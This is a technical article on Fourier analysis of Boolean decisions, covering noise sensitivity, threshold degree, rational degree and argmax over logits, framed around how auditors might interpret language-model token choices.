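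| Degree of the score | Bound from 2009, 2n^(1 − 1/2^d) | Bound from 2026, 8d√n | Alternating decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 356,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 843,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 | no limit | 40,000 | 4,000 |

At degree 5 the older formula gives a bound above a million, which rules nothing out because no decision on a million features can exceed a million. The new bound is ten times the value that the alternating decision reaches, so its constant might be improved, but it grows with d and n at the right rate.

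### A proof by counting dimensions

Just before OpenAI's release, GPT-6 Pro found a short proof of a related theorem, and Grebennikov (2026) rewrote the proof in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*. The theorem covers decisions that depend on whether a score is exactly zero, such as "exactly half of the features are present". According to Grebennikov, OpenAI's proof for signs uses roughly similar ideas and several additional ones.

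If p is a polynomial of degree d and ε is a tiny positive number, the ratio (p − ε)/(p + ε) is close to +1 where p is nonzero and equals −1 where p is zero. So it is enough to study a ratio f = p/q of two polynomials of degree at most d whose absolute value never exceeds 1.

Multiplying a function by f transforms its Fourier coefficients by a matrix that has one row and one column for each subset of the features. The entry in row S and column T is the coefficient of f on the features that belong to exactly one of S and T. For a cut-off k, the columns for subsets of at most k features and the rows for larger subsets form a submatrix. This submatrix describes how multiplying by f turns low-order terms into terms above the cut-off.

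Two facts keep the sum of the matrix's squared entries small. First, f never exceeds 1 in size, so multiplying by it can't make a function larger on average. None of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) can therefore exceed 1. Second, multiplying by f leaves many low-order functions at degree k or below. If h has degree at most k − d, then q · h has degree at most k, and f turns it into p · h, which also has degree at most k. The number of independent directions that f can push above degree k is therefore at most the number of subsets with between k − d + 1 and k features. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't exceed that number.

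Adding this up over all cut-offs counts each subset at most d times, for a total of at most d · 2ⁿ. On the other side of the inequality, a coefficient of order m appears whenever a cut-off falls between the sizes of T and S. Averaged over all T, the number of such cut-offs is half the typical distance that a random walk of m steps ends up from its start, or about √(m/2π). Dividing by 2ⁿ leaves, to a close approximation,

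Σₖ √(k/2π) · Wₖ ≤ d

Weight at high orders counts for more in this sum, so there can't be much of it. The weight at order k and above is at most about 2.5d/√k. No order exceeds n, so k is at most √n · √k, and the total influence is at most about 2.5d√n. Grebennikov gives an example that comes within a factor of π/2 of this bound.

A sign is harder to handle because its output must differ between positive and negative scores. Grebennikov doesn't think the theorem about ratios is strong enough to prove the full conjecture.

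### From total influence to the weight at high orders

Peres's blocks work for higher degrees too. With the pattern inside each block fixed, a product of d features becomes a constant times a product of at most d block variables. The score therefore has degree at most d in the m = 1/δ block variables, and OpenAI's bound limits the total influence to 8d√m. Dividing by m gives

NS(δ) ≤ 8d√δ

which Chang and colleagues also state. The conversion from noise to weight is the same as before, and it limits the weight at order k and above to about 18d/√k. To leave out at most ε of the weight, it is enough to include interactions up to an order of about 320d²/ε². The number of features doesn't appear in either formula.

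This matters in learning theory because a standard algorithm learns a decision by fitting a polynomial of degree k to labelled examples, which takes time roughly n^k. The algorithm is agnostic, meaning that it works even when no decision in the class fits the labels perfectly. To come within ε of the best error rate in the class, the polynomial can leave out only about ε² of the weight, so k has to be of order d²/ε⁴. For additive scores, this matches the exponent of 1/ε⁴ that Kalai and colleagues had obtained. For general d, the exponent obtained by Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues grew as 1/ε^(8d+4), apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on d. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) already uses OpenAI's theorem to get a degree polynomial in d/ε.

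These results describe how the weight must eventually decline, but their constants are too large to give an auditor a list of interactions that anyone could check. To guarantee 90% of the weight for a score of degree 2, the list would have to include interactions up to order 128,000. Even if the constant were 0.8, as for the alternating decision, instead of 8, the order would still be about 1,300. The bound on noise sensitivity is also above ½, and so uninformative, unless δ is below 1/(256d²), or about 0.1% for degree 2.

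The weight guaranteed at low orders also shrinks as the degree rises. Kane quotes an inequality showing that a polynomial of degree d is at least half its root-mean-square size on at least a fraction 1/(2 · 9^d) of inputs. If this inequality replaces Khintchine's in the argument for additive scores, the argument gives a weight of at least 1/(16 · 81^d) at orders up to d. At degree 2, this lower bound is about one part in 100,000.

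### A few very sensitive inputs

Majority over a million features has a total influence of about 800, but all of it comes from 0.2% of inputs. A decision would have the same total influence if, on every input, flipping any one of 800 features changed the outcome.

Boolean surface area distinguishes the two cases. Let s(x) be the number of single features whose flip changes the decision at input x. Total influence is the average of s(x), and Boolean surface area is the average of √s(x), which gives less weight to inputs where s(x) is large. The surface area would be about 28 if 800 flips changed the decision at every input, but for majority it is about 1.13, regardless of the number of features.

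Chang and colleagues prove that a decision from a score of degree d has a surface area of at most a power of log n, with an exponent that depends only on d, whereas total influence can grow as √n. They also prove that the share of inputs on which at least m single flips would change the decision is at most about 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Majority comes close to this bound. Its sensitive inputs have half a million effective flips each and make up 0.16% of all inputs, while 1/√500,000 is 0.14%.

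Their proof uses a lemma by Kabanets, Kane and Lu about fixing most of the features at random. If each feature is left free with probability 1/m and the rest are fixed, the decision is almost constant on the free features, except with probability about 1/√m, again ignoring logarithms. But if an input has at least m effective flips, at least one of them stays free more than half of the time, and the decision can then still change. Such inputs must therefore be rare.

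Some additive scores have a larger surface area than majority. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that an additive score can reach a surface area of order √log n but no more. One score that reaches this order gives feature i a weight of √(i+1) − √i, so the weights decline slowly from the first feature to the last.

Tseng and Volberg (2026), in *Small Moments of the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, study averages of other powers of s(x) and find that their behaviour changes at the square root. The 1/√m rule makes this plausible, because when the share of inputs declines at that rate, the average of any power below ½ stays bounded as features are added. Chang and colleagues prove that it stays bounded for every fixed degree. The average of s(x) itself can grow as √n, and nearly all of it then comes from the few most sensitive inputs.

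Surface area also bounds noise sensitivity, which for any decision is at most √(δ/2) times the surface area. For majority, this bound is 0.80√δ, the same as the limiting form of Peres's bound. If a higher-degree score produces a decision with a small surface area, the bound can be much tighter than 8d√δ.

### Averages over random inputs

Every bound here is an average over uniformly random inputs, so none is guaranteed to hold for a particular input. When an odd number of features, about a million, are split as evenly as possible between +1 and −1, flipping each with probability 1% typically shifts their sum by about 200 in either direction. The majority then changes nearly half the time, compared with 6.4% on average over random inputs. Someone who looks for prompts near the threshold would see the higher rate.

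Real texts, in which most features are absent, are also far from uniformly random. Suppose that each of a million features is present in one text in a thousand, independently, and that a model refuses when more than 1,000 of them are present. It refuses about half of such texts. A uniformly random input has about 500,000 features present, give or take a few thousand, so the same rule practically always refuses. Its Fourier expansion under the uniform distribution is therefore a constant with negligible corrections, and its noise sensitivity is practically zero. The noise would also be strange for real texts, because flipping 1% of the features would switch on about 10,000 absent ones, ten times as many as the text had.

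Peres notes that the proof for additive scores extends to features with graded strengths, provided each feature's distribution is symmetric around zero. This excludes rare features, whose distributions are lopsided even after subtracting the average. Peres mentions an extension to features that only need to average zero as more interesting, but does not prove it.

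## Threshold degree, the lowest order of score that reproduces a decision

The bounds on high-order weight limit how complicated the sign of a given score can be on average. We can also start from a decision and look for the simplest score that reproduces it. The threshold degree of a decision is the smallest d for which some score of Fourier degree d is never zero and has the right sign on every input. Majority has threshold degree 1, although its Fourier degree is n. For parity both degrees are n, so a score that only has to match parity in sign still needs degree n.

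### XOR has no additive score

Suppose a bilingual model answers in the language of the user's text unless the user asks for a translation into the other language. Let x₁ be +1 when the text is in German and −1 when it is in English, and let x₂ be +1 when the user asks for a translation and −1 otherwise. The model should reply in German when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is +1. This decision is XOR ("exclusive or"), and it equals −x₁x₂, where +1 means replying in German.

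No additive score w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the right sign on all four inputs. Its values on the two inputs where both features are present or both are absent add up to 2w₀, because the terms with w₁ and w₂ cancel. Its values on the other two inputs also add up to 2w₀. But the model should reply in English on the first two inputs, so their sum must be negative, and in German on the other two, so their sum must be positive. The score −x₁x₂ has the right sign on all four inputs and has degree 2, so the threshold degree of XOR is 2.

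The AND of two features has threshold degree 1, so its interaction may come entirely from the readout. But if a model that chooses between two tokens gets the translation example right on all four inputs, its score must already contain an interaction between the example's two features.

### Matching a decision exactly, closely or only in sign

Approximate degree lies between Fourier degree and threshold degree. It is the lowest degree of a score that stays within a fixed error ε of the decision at every input, usually with ε = 1/3. The score for a +1 input must then lie between 2/3 and 4/3, whereas for threshold degree it can be any positive number.

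*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (Sherstov and Wu, 2019) describes threshold degree as the limit of approximate degree as ε approaches 1. This is because any score with the right signs can be scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. If its smallest absolute value is then μ, the score is never further than 1 − μ from the decision. That error is below 1 but may be extremely close to it.

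| Decision on n features | Threshold degree | Approximate degree, ε = 1/3 | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (n odd) | 1 | proportional to n | n |
| OR (at least one feature is present) | 1 | proportional to √n | n |
| Parity | n | n | n |
| A function of the number of present features that changes r times | r | at least r | at least r |

The last row follows from an averaging argument that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert introduced in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Suppose a score of degree d reproduces a decision that depends only on i, the number of features present. The decision is the same on all inputs with i features present, so the score's average over those inputs has the right sign.

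The average is also a polynomial in i of degree at most d. This is easier to see if the variables are 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, which doesn't change the degree. A product of k such variables is 1 only when all k features are present. Among inputs with i present features, the share for which this happens is i(i − 1)…(i − k + 1) divided by n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1), a polynomial of degree k in i. A polynomial that changes sign r times has at least r roots, so d must be at least r. Degree r is also enough, because a product of r linear factors can have one root at each sign change.

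Majority, AND and OR each change value once as the number of present features rises, so their threshold degree is 1. "Exactly half of the features are present" changes twice, so its threshold degree is 2. Parity changes at each of the n steps, so its threshold degree is n.

OR shows how much the required degree can rise when a score must be close to the decision's value of ±1, as well as match its sign. The number of present features minus ½ is an additive score for OR, but its values run from −½ to n − ½, so most of them are far from ±1. Now take a score p of degree d that is within 1/3 of OR everywhere, and let P(y) be its average when each feature is present independently with probability y. P is a polynomial of degree at most d whose values stay between −4/3 and 4/3 for y between 0 and 1. When no feature is present, p is at most −2/3, and switching on any one of the n features raises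 it to at least 2/3. The slope of P at y = 0 is therefore at least 4n/3.

A polynomial of degree d whose values stay within a range of height h on an interval of length 1 has a slope of at most h · d², by a classical inequality of Markov. Here h is 8/3, so d is at least √(n/2), which means at least 708 for a million features. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* uses a more general form of this argument and cites constructions whose degree matches √n up to a constant factor. Majority is even harder to approximate because its jump lies in the middle of the interval, where a bounded polynomial can't be as steep as at the ends.

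### Proving that no low-degree score exists

One suitable score is enough to show that a decision has threshold degree at most d. Showing that the degree is higher than d means ruling out infinitely many scores, but a single probability distribution over inputs can always do this. O'Donnell and Servedio's *New degree bounds for polynomial threshold functions* states that the threshold degree of f exceeds d exactly when some distribution makes f uncorrelated with every product of at most d features. This means that the average of f(x) · x^S under that distribution is zero for every set S of at most d features, including the empty set, where x^S is the product of the features in S.

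Such a distribution rules out every score of degree d. A score p of degree d is a weighted sum of these products, so the average of f(x) · p(x) is zero. But if p had the same sign as f on every input, f(x) · p(x) would always be positive, and so would its average.

For the converse, turn each input x into a point whose coordinates are the numbers f(x) · x^S, one for each S of at most d features. A score's coefficients define a direction in this space, and the score has the right sign at x if the point for x lies on the positive side in that direction. A suitable score therefore exists exactly when some plane through the origin has all the points strictly on one side. If there is no such plane, the origin is a weighted average of the points, and the weights are the distribution.

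On inputs from such a distribution, an auditor who examines at most d features at a time will also find nothing that predicts the decision, because both outcomes are equally likely whatever values those features take. In the translation example, if all four inputs are equally likely, someone who knows only that the text is in German can't predict the language of the reply, and neither can someone who knows only that the user asked for a translation.

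The uniform distribution works for parity at every d below n. Multiplying x₁x₂…xₙ by a product of fewer than n variables cancels those variables and leaves at least one other, so what remains averages to zero. Parity therefore has threshold degree n.

O'Donnell and Servedio generalise this to an XOR of any two decisions that depend on separate features, and show that its threshold degree is the sum of the two decisions' threshold degrees. Multiplying a score for one decision by a score for the other gives a score of that degree, up to a change of sign. No lower degree works. When each group of features is drawn independently from the distribution that rules out lower degrees for its own decision, any product with fewer variables than the sum has zero correlation with the XOR, because it includes fewer variables from at least one group than that decision's threshold degree.

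Suppose one majority vote over thousands of features decides whether the text is German, and another vote over different features decides whether the user wants a translation. The XOR of the two decisions, which is true when only one of them is true, still has a threshold degree of exactly 2. Other combinations can require a much higher degree, and even the AND of two linear threshold functions can have a threshold degree proportional to n, the number of input features.

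### Short rules that need high-degree scores

A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. It is a list of rules, each of which applies when all of its features are present, and the outcome is +1 if at least one rule applies. An auditor would find such a list useful, for example "refuse if the request concerns a poison and names a person, or if it concerns a weapon and a school".

If no rule names more than w features, the threshold degree is at most w, however many rules there are. The number of rules that apply, minus ½, is a score of degree w with the right sign. Long rules are different. Minsky and Papert found a formula with m rules of 4m² features each, or n = 4m³ features in total, whose threshold degree is at least m. Measured in n, this is about 0.63 · n^(1/3). The proof again reduces a score on many features to a polynomial in one variable:

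1. Let zᵢ be the number of features in rule i that are absent. The decision is +1 when at least one zᵢ is zero.
2. Take a score of degree d for this decision and average it over all inputs with the same z₁, …, zₘ. The result has the right sign and is a polynomial of degree at most d in the zᵢ.
3. Set zᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² for t = 0, 1, …, 2m. These are whole numbers below 4m², so there are inputs with these counts. For odd t exactly one zᵢ is zero and the decision is +1. For even t none is zero and the decision is −1.
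4. As a function of t, the polynomial has degree at most 2d. It changes sign 2m times, so d is at least m.

With 62 rules of 15,376 features each, the formula has just under a million features and needs a score of degree at least 62. O'Donnell and Servedio give another proof, which uses the binomial coefficients C(2m, t) as the weights of the distribution that rules out lower degrees. Klivans and Servedio showed that a DNF formula whose size is at most a fixed power of n has threshold degree at most of order n^(1/3) · log n, so no DNF formula of such a size needs a much higher degree than this one.

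A DNF formula has two layers, an OR on top of ANDs. Constant-depth circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and their size is at most a power of n. For decades nobody improved on Minsky and Papert's exponent of 1/3 for such circuits. O'Donnell and Servedio improved the bound by a power of log n by taking the XOR of several copies of their formula, and later work raised it to √n. Sherstov and Wu constructed circuits with k layers and threshold degree of about n^((k−1)/(k+1)). The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

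| Layers | Threshold degree of the hardest known circuits | For a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(1/3) | 100 |
| 3 | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 4 | n^(3/5) | 4,000 |
| 9 | n^(4/5) | 63,000 |

With enough layers, the exponent can be made as close to 1 as desired. For three or more layers, the best upper limit Sherstov and Wu knew of was a constant times n, which holds for every decision.

The construction repeats one step several times. The step replaces every input of a circuit with a copy of Minsky and Papert's formula, which raises the threshold degree but also multiplies the number of features. It then keeps only the inputs in which few features are present. Listing the positions of those features describes such an input with far fewer variables, so the threshold degree ends up larger relative to the number of variables. Most of the proof is spent showing that the degree stays high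 on this restricted set of inputs.

These results apply to scores that must be right on every input. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had shown that constant-depth circuits have almost all of their Fourier weight at orders up to a power of log n, so a score of much lower degree can match such a circuit on nearly all uniformly random inputs.

The distinction is useful in learning theory because a score of degree d is a weighted sum of products of up to d features, so linear programming can fit one to labelled examples in time roughly n^d. This works for examples from any distribution, unlike methods that rely on Fourier weight under the uniform distribution. Sherstov and Wu note that their bound rules out this method for constant-depth circuits in general.

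### Almost every decision has threshold degree about n/2

Low-degree scores produce only a small fraction of the possible decisions, which can be shown by counting. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs and therefore 2^1,048,576 possible decisions. A score of degree at most 9 has 431,910 coefficients. Each input defines a plane in the space of coefficients, on which the score at that input is zero. These planes divide the space into regions, and two scores make the same decision on every input exactly when they lie in the same region.

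With N = 2ⁿ inputs and m coefficients, a classical formula limits the number of regions to

2 · [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, m − 1)]

Dividing by the total number of decisions, 2^N, gives the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than m heads. For 20 features, the expected number of heads is about 524,288, with a standard deviation of 512. For degree 9, m is 431,910, which is 180 standard deviations below the expected number. Fewer than one decision in 10^7,000 therefore has a threshold degree of 9 or less.

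The same count shows that, for large n, almost every decision has threshold degree at least n/2, rounded down. Upper limits took longer to prove. Razborov and Rudich showed that degree 0.95n is enough for almost every decision, and Alon lowered this to 0.89n. O'Donnell and Servedio (2007), in *Extremal properties of polynomial threshold functions*, lowered it further, to n/2 plus a term of order √(n log n). Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, removed the extra term, proving a conjecture from 1991. For large n, almost every decision has threshold degree exactly n/2 if n is even, and one of the two nearest whole numbers if n is odd.

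Anthony's proof turns the question into one about Reed–Muller codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords list the values of low-degree polynomials with arithmetic modulo 2. A random half of each codeword is erased. The chance that a random decision has no score of degree d is at most twice the chance that the remaining half fails to determine the codeword. Results on these codes show that, at the required degree, the remaining half almost always determines the codeword.

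Anthony (2026), in *Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions*, finds that at every degree the logarithm of the number of decisions is close to the logarithm of the upper limit on regions. On 20 features there are about 2^340 linear threshold functions, and at most about 2^2,879 decisions of threshold degree 2 or less. For low degrees, specifying one decision on n features takes about n bits per coefficient of its score. With a million features, that is 10¹² bits for an additive score and 5 × 10¹⁷ bits for a score with pairs, while an arbitrary decision takes 2^1,000,000 bits.

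A random decision is a table of coin tosses, and no physical network could store such a table for a million features. These counts are therefore weak evidence about the threshold degrees of trained models, and the results on formulas and circuits are a better guide to decisions that a network could compute. The counts do show that saying a model has a low threshold degree is a strong claim. Establishing that a model's choice between two tokens always came from an additive score would rule out nearly every conceivable decision.

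Decisions with very few positive inputs are an exception to the typical case. O'Donnell and Servedio's 2007 paper shows that if a decision is +1 on only M inputs, its threshold degree is at most log₂ M, rounded down, plus 1. AND is +1 on one input and has threshold degree 1. If only a thousand exact combinations of features trigger a behaviour, its threshold degree is at most 10, even with a million features. The limit is less useful for a trigger that involves 20 particular features and ignores the rest, because an enormous number of combinations then trigger the behaviour. But the threshold degree can't exceed 20 anyway when the decision depends on only 20 features.

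### The number of terms and the size of the weights

A score can have low degree without having few terms, and vice versa. Parity needs degree n, but its score has only one term. An auditor who knew which product to use could write that score in one line, but a search through all products from smallest to largest would reach it last.

The length also depends on notation. If the variables are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, parity becomes the product of the factors 2yᵢ − 1, which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. The threshold degree is the same in both notations.

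After a small change, parity needs a long score in the original notation too. The change gives each factor two candidate features and a third feature that selects between them, for 3n features in all. Krause and Pudlák proved that when any decision of threshold degree d is changed this way, every score for the result has at least 2^d terms, which is 2ⁿ for parity. Sherstov and Wu use the same change to turn their bounds on degree into nearly exponential bounds on the number of terms. For almost every decision, the shortest score has at least 0.11 · 2ⁿ terms.

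An additive score has at most n + 1 terms, but its weights may have to be enormous. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the score's sign, so weight sizes are compared using whole-number weights. Suppose the features encode two binary numbers of n/2 digits each, and the decision is which number is larger. A natural score gives every digit its place value, so the largest weight is about 2^(n/2). Håstad, in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, reports that no score can make the largest weight much smaller.

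Every linear threshold function has a score whose weights are at most 2^(−n) · (n + 1)^((n+1)/2), so each weight needs at most about ½n log₂ n − n binary digits. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) traces a bound of this order to 1961 and notes that more than thirty years passed before anyone found a decision that needs weights that large.

Håstad (1994) constructs one for n = 2^m. He treats the n features as the values of a smaller decision on m variables and lists its Fourier coefficients from low order to high. The outcome is the sign of the last nonzero coefficient. Each coefficient is a sum of the features with plus and minus signs, so an additive score works if each coefficient has enough weight to override all the earlier ones. Håstad proves that a coefficient of order k, for k at least 2, needs more than 2^(k−1) − 1 times the weight of the one before it,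 and these factors multiply along the list.

For 2²⁰ features, just over a million, every weight in such a score has more than 9.4 million binary digits, and the full list of weights takes up over a terabyte. Networks typically store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so an output layer that adds up a million on/off features can't make this decision. Less contrived scores need fewer digits. Håstad notes that if the weights point in a random direction, whole numbers whose length in digits is proportional to n almost always suffice.

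Håstad (2025), in *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs*, gave an efficient algorithm that takes any additive score and finds one with weights of order n² digits that makes the same decision on every input. Håstad also observes that checking whether two lists of weights always give the same decision is co-NP-complete, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. An auditor with two complete lists of weights may therefore have no practical way to tell whether they always give the same decision, even for plain sums.

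Scores with interactions can need far larger weights. *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (Podolskii, 2012) shows that for some decisions and some choices of degree, the total weight must be at least 2 to the power of a constant times 2^(2n/5), so its number of digits is exponential in n. Raising the degree limit can help. With no limit, any decision is the sign of its own Fourier expansion, and multiplying the coefficients by 2ⁿ makes them whole numbers of at most 2ⁿ in size.

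### Ratios of low-degree scores

Dividing one low-degree score by another can produce a high-degree decision, just as taking a sign can. The rational degree of a decision is the smallest d for which the decision equals p/q on every input, where p and q have degree at most d and q is never zero. Since p/q has the same sign as p · q, the threshold degree is at most twice the rational degree. The rational degree is at most the Fourier degree, because q can be 1.

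In 1994 Nisan and Szegedy published a question by Lance Fortnow: can the rational degree be much smaller than the Fourier degree? *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* settled it in 2026 by proving that, for some constant C,

Fourier degree ≤ C · (rational degree) · (threshold degree)² · log(rational degree)

Together with the limit on threshold degree, this means that the Fourier degree is at most about the cube of the rational degree, up to a logarithmic factor.

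The proof uses threshold degree to find an input where few separate groups of features can each change the decision. Take a score of degree d for the decision, and choose the input where its absolute value is largest. Suppose that flipping all the features in any one of b separate groups changes the decision. Give each group a single variable that records whether it has flipped. The score starts at its extreme value and changes sign when any one group flips, as in the argument for OR, so Markov's inequality gives b ≤ 2d². Every decision with an additive score therefore has an input where at most two separate groups of features can each change the outcome. For majority, the input with every feature present is an example, because any group that changes the outcome there must contain more than half of the features.

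A low threshold degree alone doesn't limit the Fourier degree, as majority shows. But the theorem implies that the rational degree of majority is at least of order n/log n, so no ratio of low-degree scores can replace the sign. The same paper proves a similar bound: up to logarithmic factors, the Fourier degree is at most the square of the threshold degree times the degree of the decision as a polynomial modulo 2. Parity has degree 1 modulo 2 but threshold degree n, while majority has threshold degree 1. If both degrees are low, the Fourier degree must also be low, so the decision depends on a limited number of features.

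The three degrees differ widely for a DNF formula with 1,000 rules of 1,000 features each, where no two rules share a feature. Its Fourier degree is 1,000,000 and its rational degree is 1,000. Its threshold degree is at most of order √(1,000 · log 1,000), a bound of roughly 100 if the constant is close to 1.

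## Argmax over many outputs, once and repeatedly

When a model chooses between two tokens, the sign of one score determines the choice, and an additive score can't produce XOR. Language models choose among roughly 100,000 tokens, each with its own logit. Additive logits can produce XOR with only three tokens, and any decision with enough tokens.

### A token wins when it beats every rival

Argmax picks token A when A's logit is higher than every other token's. Each comparison depends on the sign of the difference between two logits. If the logits are additive, their difference is too, so each comparison is a linear threshold function. The inputs where such a function is +1 lie on one side of a plane, and that side is called a halfspace. The inputs for which argmax picks A are therefore an intersection of halfspaces, one for each other token. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes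 in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) writes out the inequalities that define these intersections for the output layers of real models.

The bilingual model from the discussion of XOR should reply in German when exactly one of two features is present: the text is in German (x₁), or the user asks for a translation (x₂). Suppose it can open its reply with "Ja", "Yes" or "Sure". "Ja" has a constant logit of 1, "Yes" has the logit x₁ + x₂, and "Sure" has the logit −(x₁ + x₂).

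| German text, x₁ | Translation, x₂ | "Ja" | "Yes" | "Sure" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | "Yes" |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Ja" |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Ja" |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | "Sure" |

"Ja" wins exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ, although none of the logits contains an interaction. Each of the two English words wins on one of the two inputs where x₁ = x₂. Taking the maximum of their logits creates the product, because that maximum is |x₁ + x₂|, which equals 1 + x₁x₂ on all four inputs. The lead of "Ja" over its best rival is therefore 1 − (1 + x₁x₂) = −x₁x₂, the same degree-2 score that a model with only two tokens would need.

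### Every decision on 16 features

The same idea works for any decision on n features. The target token has a constant logit of n − 1, and each input v on which it should lose has a rival token with logit v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ. When x equals v, every term is +1, so the rival's logit is n. On any other input, at least one term is −1, so the rival's logit is at most n − 2. Each rival therefore beats the target only on its own input.

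Sixteen features give 65,536 possible inputs, so a target and at most 65,536 rivals are enough for any decision. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is large enough to include them all. By contrast, a single additive score on 16 features can produce at most about 2^213 of the 2^65,536 possible decisions, according to the formula that bounds the number of decisions from scores of a given degree.

For parity, no other choice of additive logits uses fewer rivals. Suppose one rival could beat the target on two inputs u and v where the target should lose. These inputs have the same parity, so they differ in at least two features. Flipping any one of those features in u gives an input where the target should win, so each flip must lower the rival's lead by more than its whole lead at u. Because the lead is additive, flipping all of them lowers it by more than twice that amount, which makes it negative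 at v and contradicts the assumption that the rival wins there. Each rival can therefore beat the target on at most one input where the target should lose. Parity on n features has 2^(n−1) such inputs, so it needs at least that many rivals. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one target token can follow the parity of 17 features but not of 18.

An outcome that covers many tokens is much easier to arrange. Readers of the bilingual model's reply care which language it is in, not which word comes first. Let S be the sum of all n features, and assign one token to each possible value c of S, with the logit 2cS − c². This logit equals S² − (S − c)², and S² is the same for every token, so the token whose c equals S wins. The logits are additive, and there are only n + 1 of them. If the tokens alternate between German and English words as c increases, the language of the reply follows the parity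 of all n features. With 100,000 tokens, n can be as large as 99,999.

Real output layers are more restricted than these examples, because they compute all the logits from a vector much shorter than the vocabulary. Grivas and colleagues give about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 vector entries as typical of translation models. The construction for 16 features would meet this restriction, since its logits depend on only 16 numbers and constants. But a short vector can make it impossible for a token to win on any input. If the example had a fourth token with a constant logit of 0, its logit would always be the average of the logits of "Yes" and "Sure", so it could never exceed both.

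Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can't win. For each token, they first used a fast method to look for a vector that makes the token win. The method starts from the token's own weights and, whenever another token is ahead, reflects the vector across the plane where the two tie. If this failed, they used linear programming to determine whether the intersection of halfspaces is empty. Thirteen of the translation models had such tokens, but none of the language models did. The tokens were rare and mostly noise, such as fragments with no use in a translation.

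If the intersection is empty, the output weights alone guarantee that no input can make argmax pick the token. Sampling can still pick it. A nonempty intersection doesn't prove that some input makes argmax pick the token, because the search allows any vector with entries between −100 and 100, including many that the rest of the network may never produce.

### Two rivals can require a score of very high order

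XOR needed three additive logits or one score of degree 2. Some other decisions also need only three additive logits, but a single score needs a much higher degree to reproduce them. Suppose A has two rivals. A wins when two linear threshold functions, f and g, are both +1, so the decision is f AND g. To compare the two options, we need the lowest degree of a single score that reproduces this decision.

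Minsky and Papert studied this problem for two majorities on separate groups of features, and proved that the degree grows without limit as features are added. O'Donnell and Servedio later showed that it is at least of order log n / log log n. An upper limit of order log n, by Beigel, Reingold and Spielman, uses ratios of polynomials. Suppose that p₁/q₁ is always within less than ½ of f, that p₂/q₂ is equally close to g, and that both denominators are always positive. The sum f + g − 1 is +1 when both functions are +1, and otherwise −1 or −3. Replacing f and g by their ratios changes this sum by less than 1, so its sign stays the same. Multiplying by q₁q₂ then removes the denominators and leaves the score

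p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ − q₁q₂

If the ratios have degree d, the score has degree at most 2d. Ratios are much better than polynomials at approximating a jump. To stay within 1/3 of majority, a polynomial needs a degree proportional to n, while a ratio needs only about log n.

Sherstov proved the converse, that any score that reproduces f AND g yields ratios that approximate f and g, with a degree only a few times higher. For two majorities, this closes the gap and gives a threshold degree of order log n. It also shows that a harder example requires a linear threshold function that no low-degree ratio can approximate.

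Sherstov (2009), in *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials*, finds such a function by choosing whole-number weights at random from a range that grows exponentially with n. For a typical choice of weights, low-degree polynomials can barely distinguish inputs whose weighted sums leave different remainders when divided by a suitable power of 2. A ratio of polynomials in the separate features therefore does no better than a ratio of polynomials in the sum alone. Approximating the sign of a whole number between −2^(cn) and 2^(cn), where c is a constant, takes a ratio of degree proportional to n. The AND of two such functions also requires degree proportional to n, so additive logits for three tokens can produce a decision whose threshold degree is proportional to n. The threshold degree of a decision can't exceed n, so only the constant of proportionality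 could be larger.

The random construction succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/12), but it doesn't identify a particular set of weights that works. *The Hardest Halfspace* (Sherstov, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes suitable weights in polynomial time. The best previous explicit example had a threshold degree of order √n.

The weights in these examples differ in size by factors that grow exponentially with n, which makes them unlikely in a trained network. When the weights are whole numbers that sum to at most N, a ratio of degree proportional to log N can approximate the sign, and Beigel, Reingold and Spielman's argument then limits the threshold degree of the AND to the same order. With a million features and 32-bit whole-number weights, N is below 2^52, so the threshold degree could be a few hundred but nowhere near a million. The argument gives no useful limit for a full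 vocabulary. With k rivals, each ratio has to be within 1/k of its threshold function, and removing k denominators multiplies the degree by k. For 99,999 rivals, the resulting limit is above a million, but a decision on a million features never needs a degree higher than a million.

### How sensitive the winner is on average

A decision with a very high threshold degree can still be fairly stable. Sherstov's AND changes only when at least one of its two comparisons changes, so its total influence is at most twice the limit for one linear threshold function, or about 1,600 for a million features. The same sum for 99,999 rivals would give a limit of about 80 million, which is uninformative because total influence can't exceed a million.

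Kane (2013), in *The Average Sensitivity of an Intersection of Half Spaces*, proves a far better bound. With k rivals, the total influence is at most of order √(n log k). The proof adds the rivals one at a time:

1. Let pₘ be the share of inputs on which rival m beats A and no earlier rival does. These shares add up to at most 1.
2. Swap presence and absence wherever necessary, so that every feature helps rival m against A. Adding rival m then raises the total influence by at most 2pₘ times the average sum of the features on the inputs that it newly takes from A.
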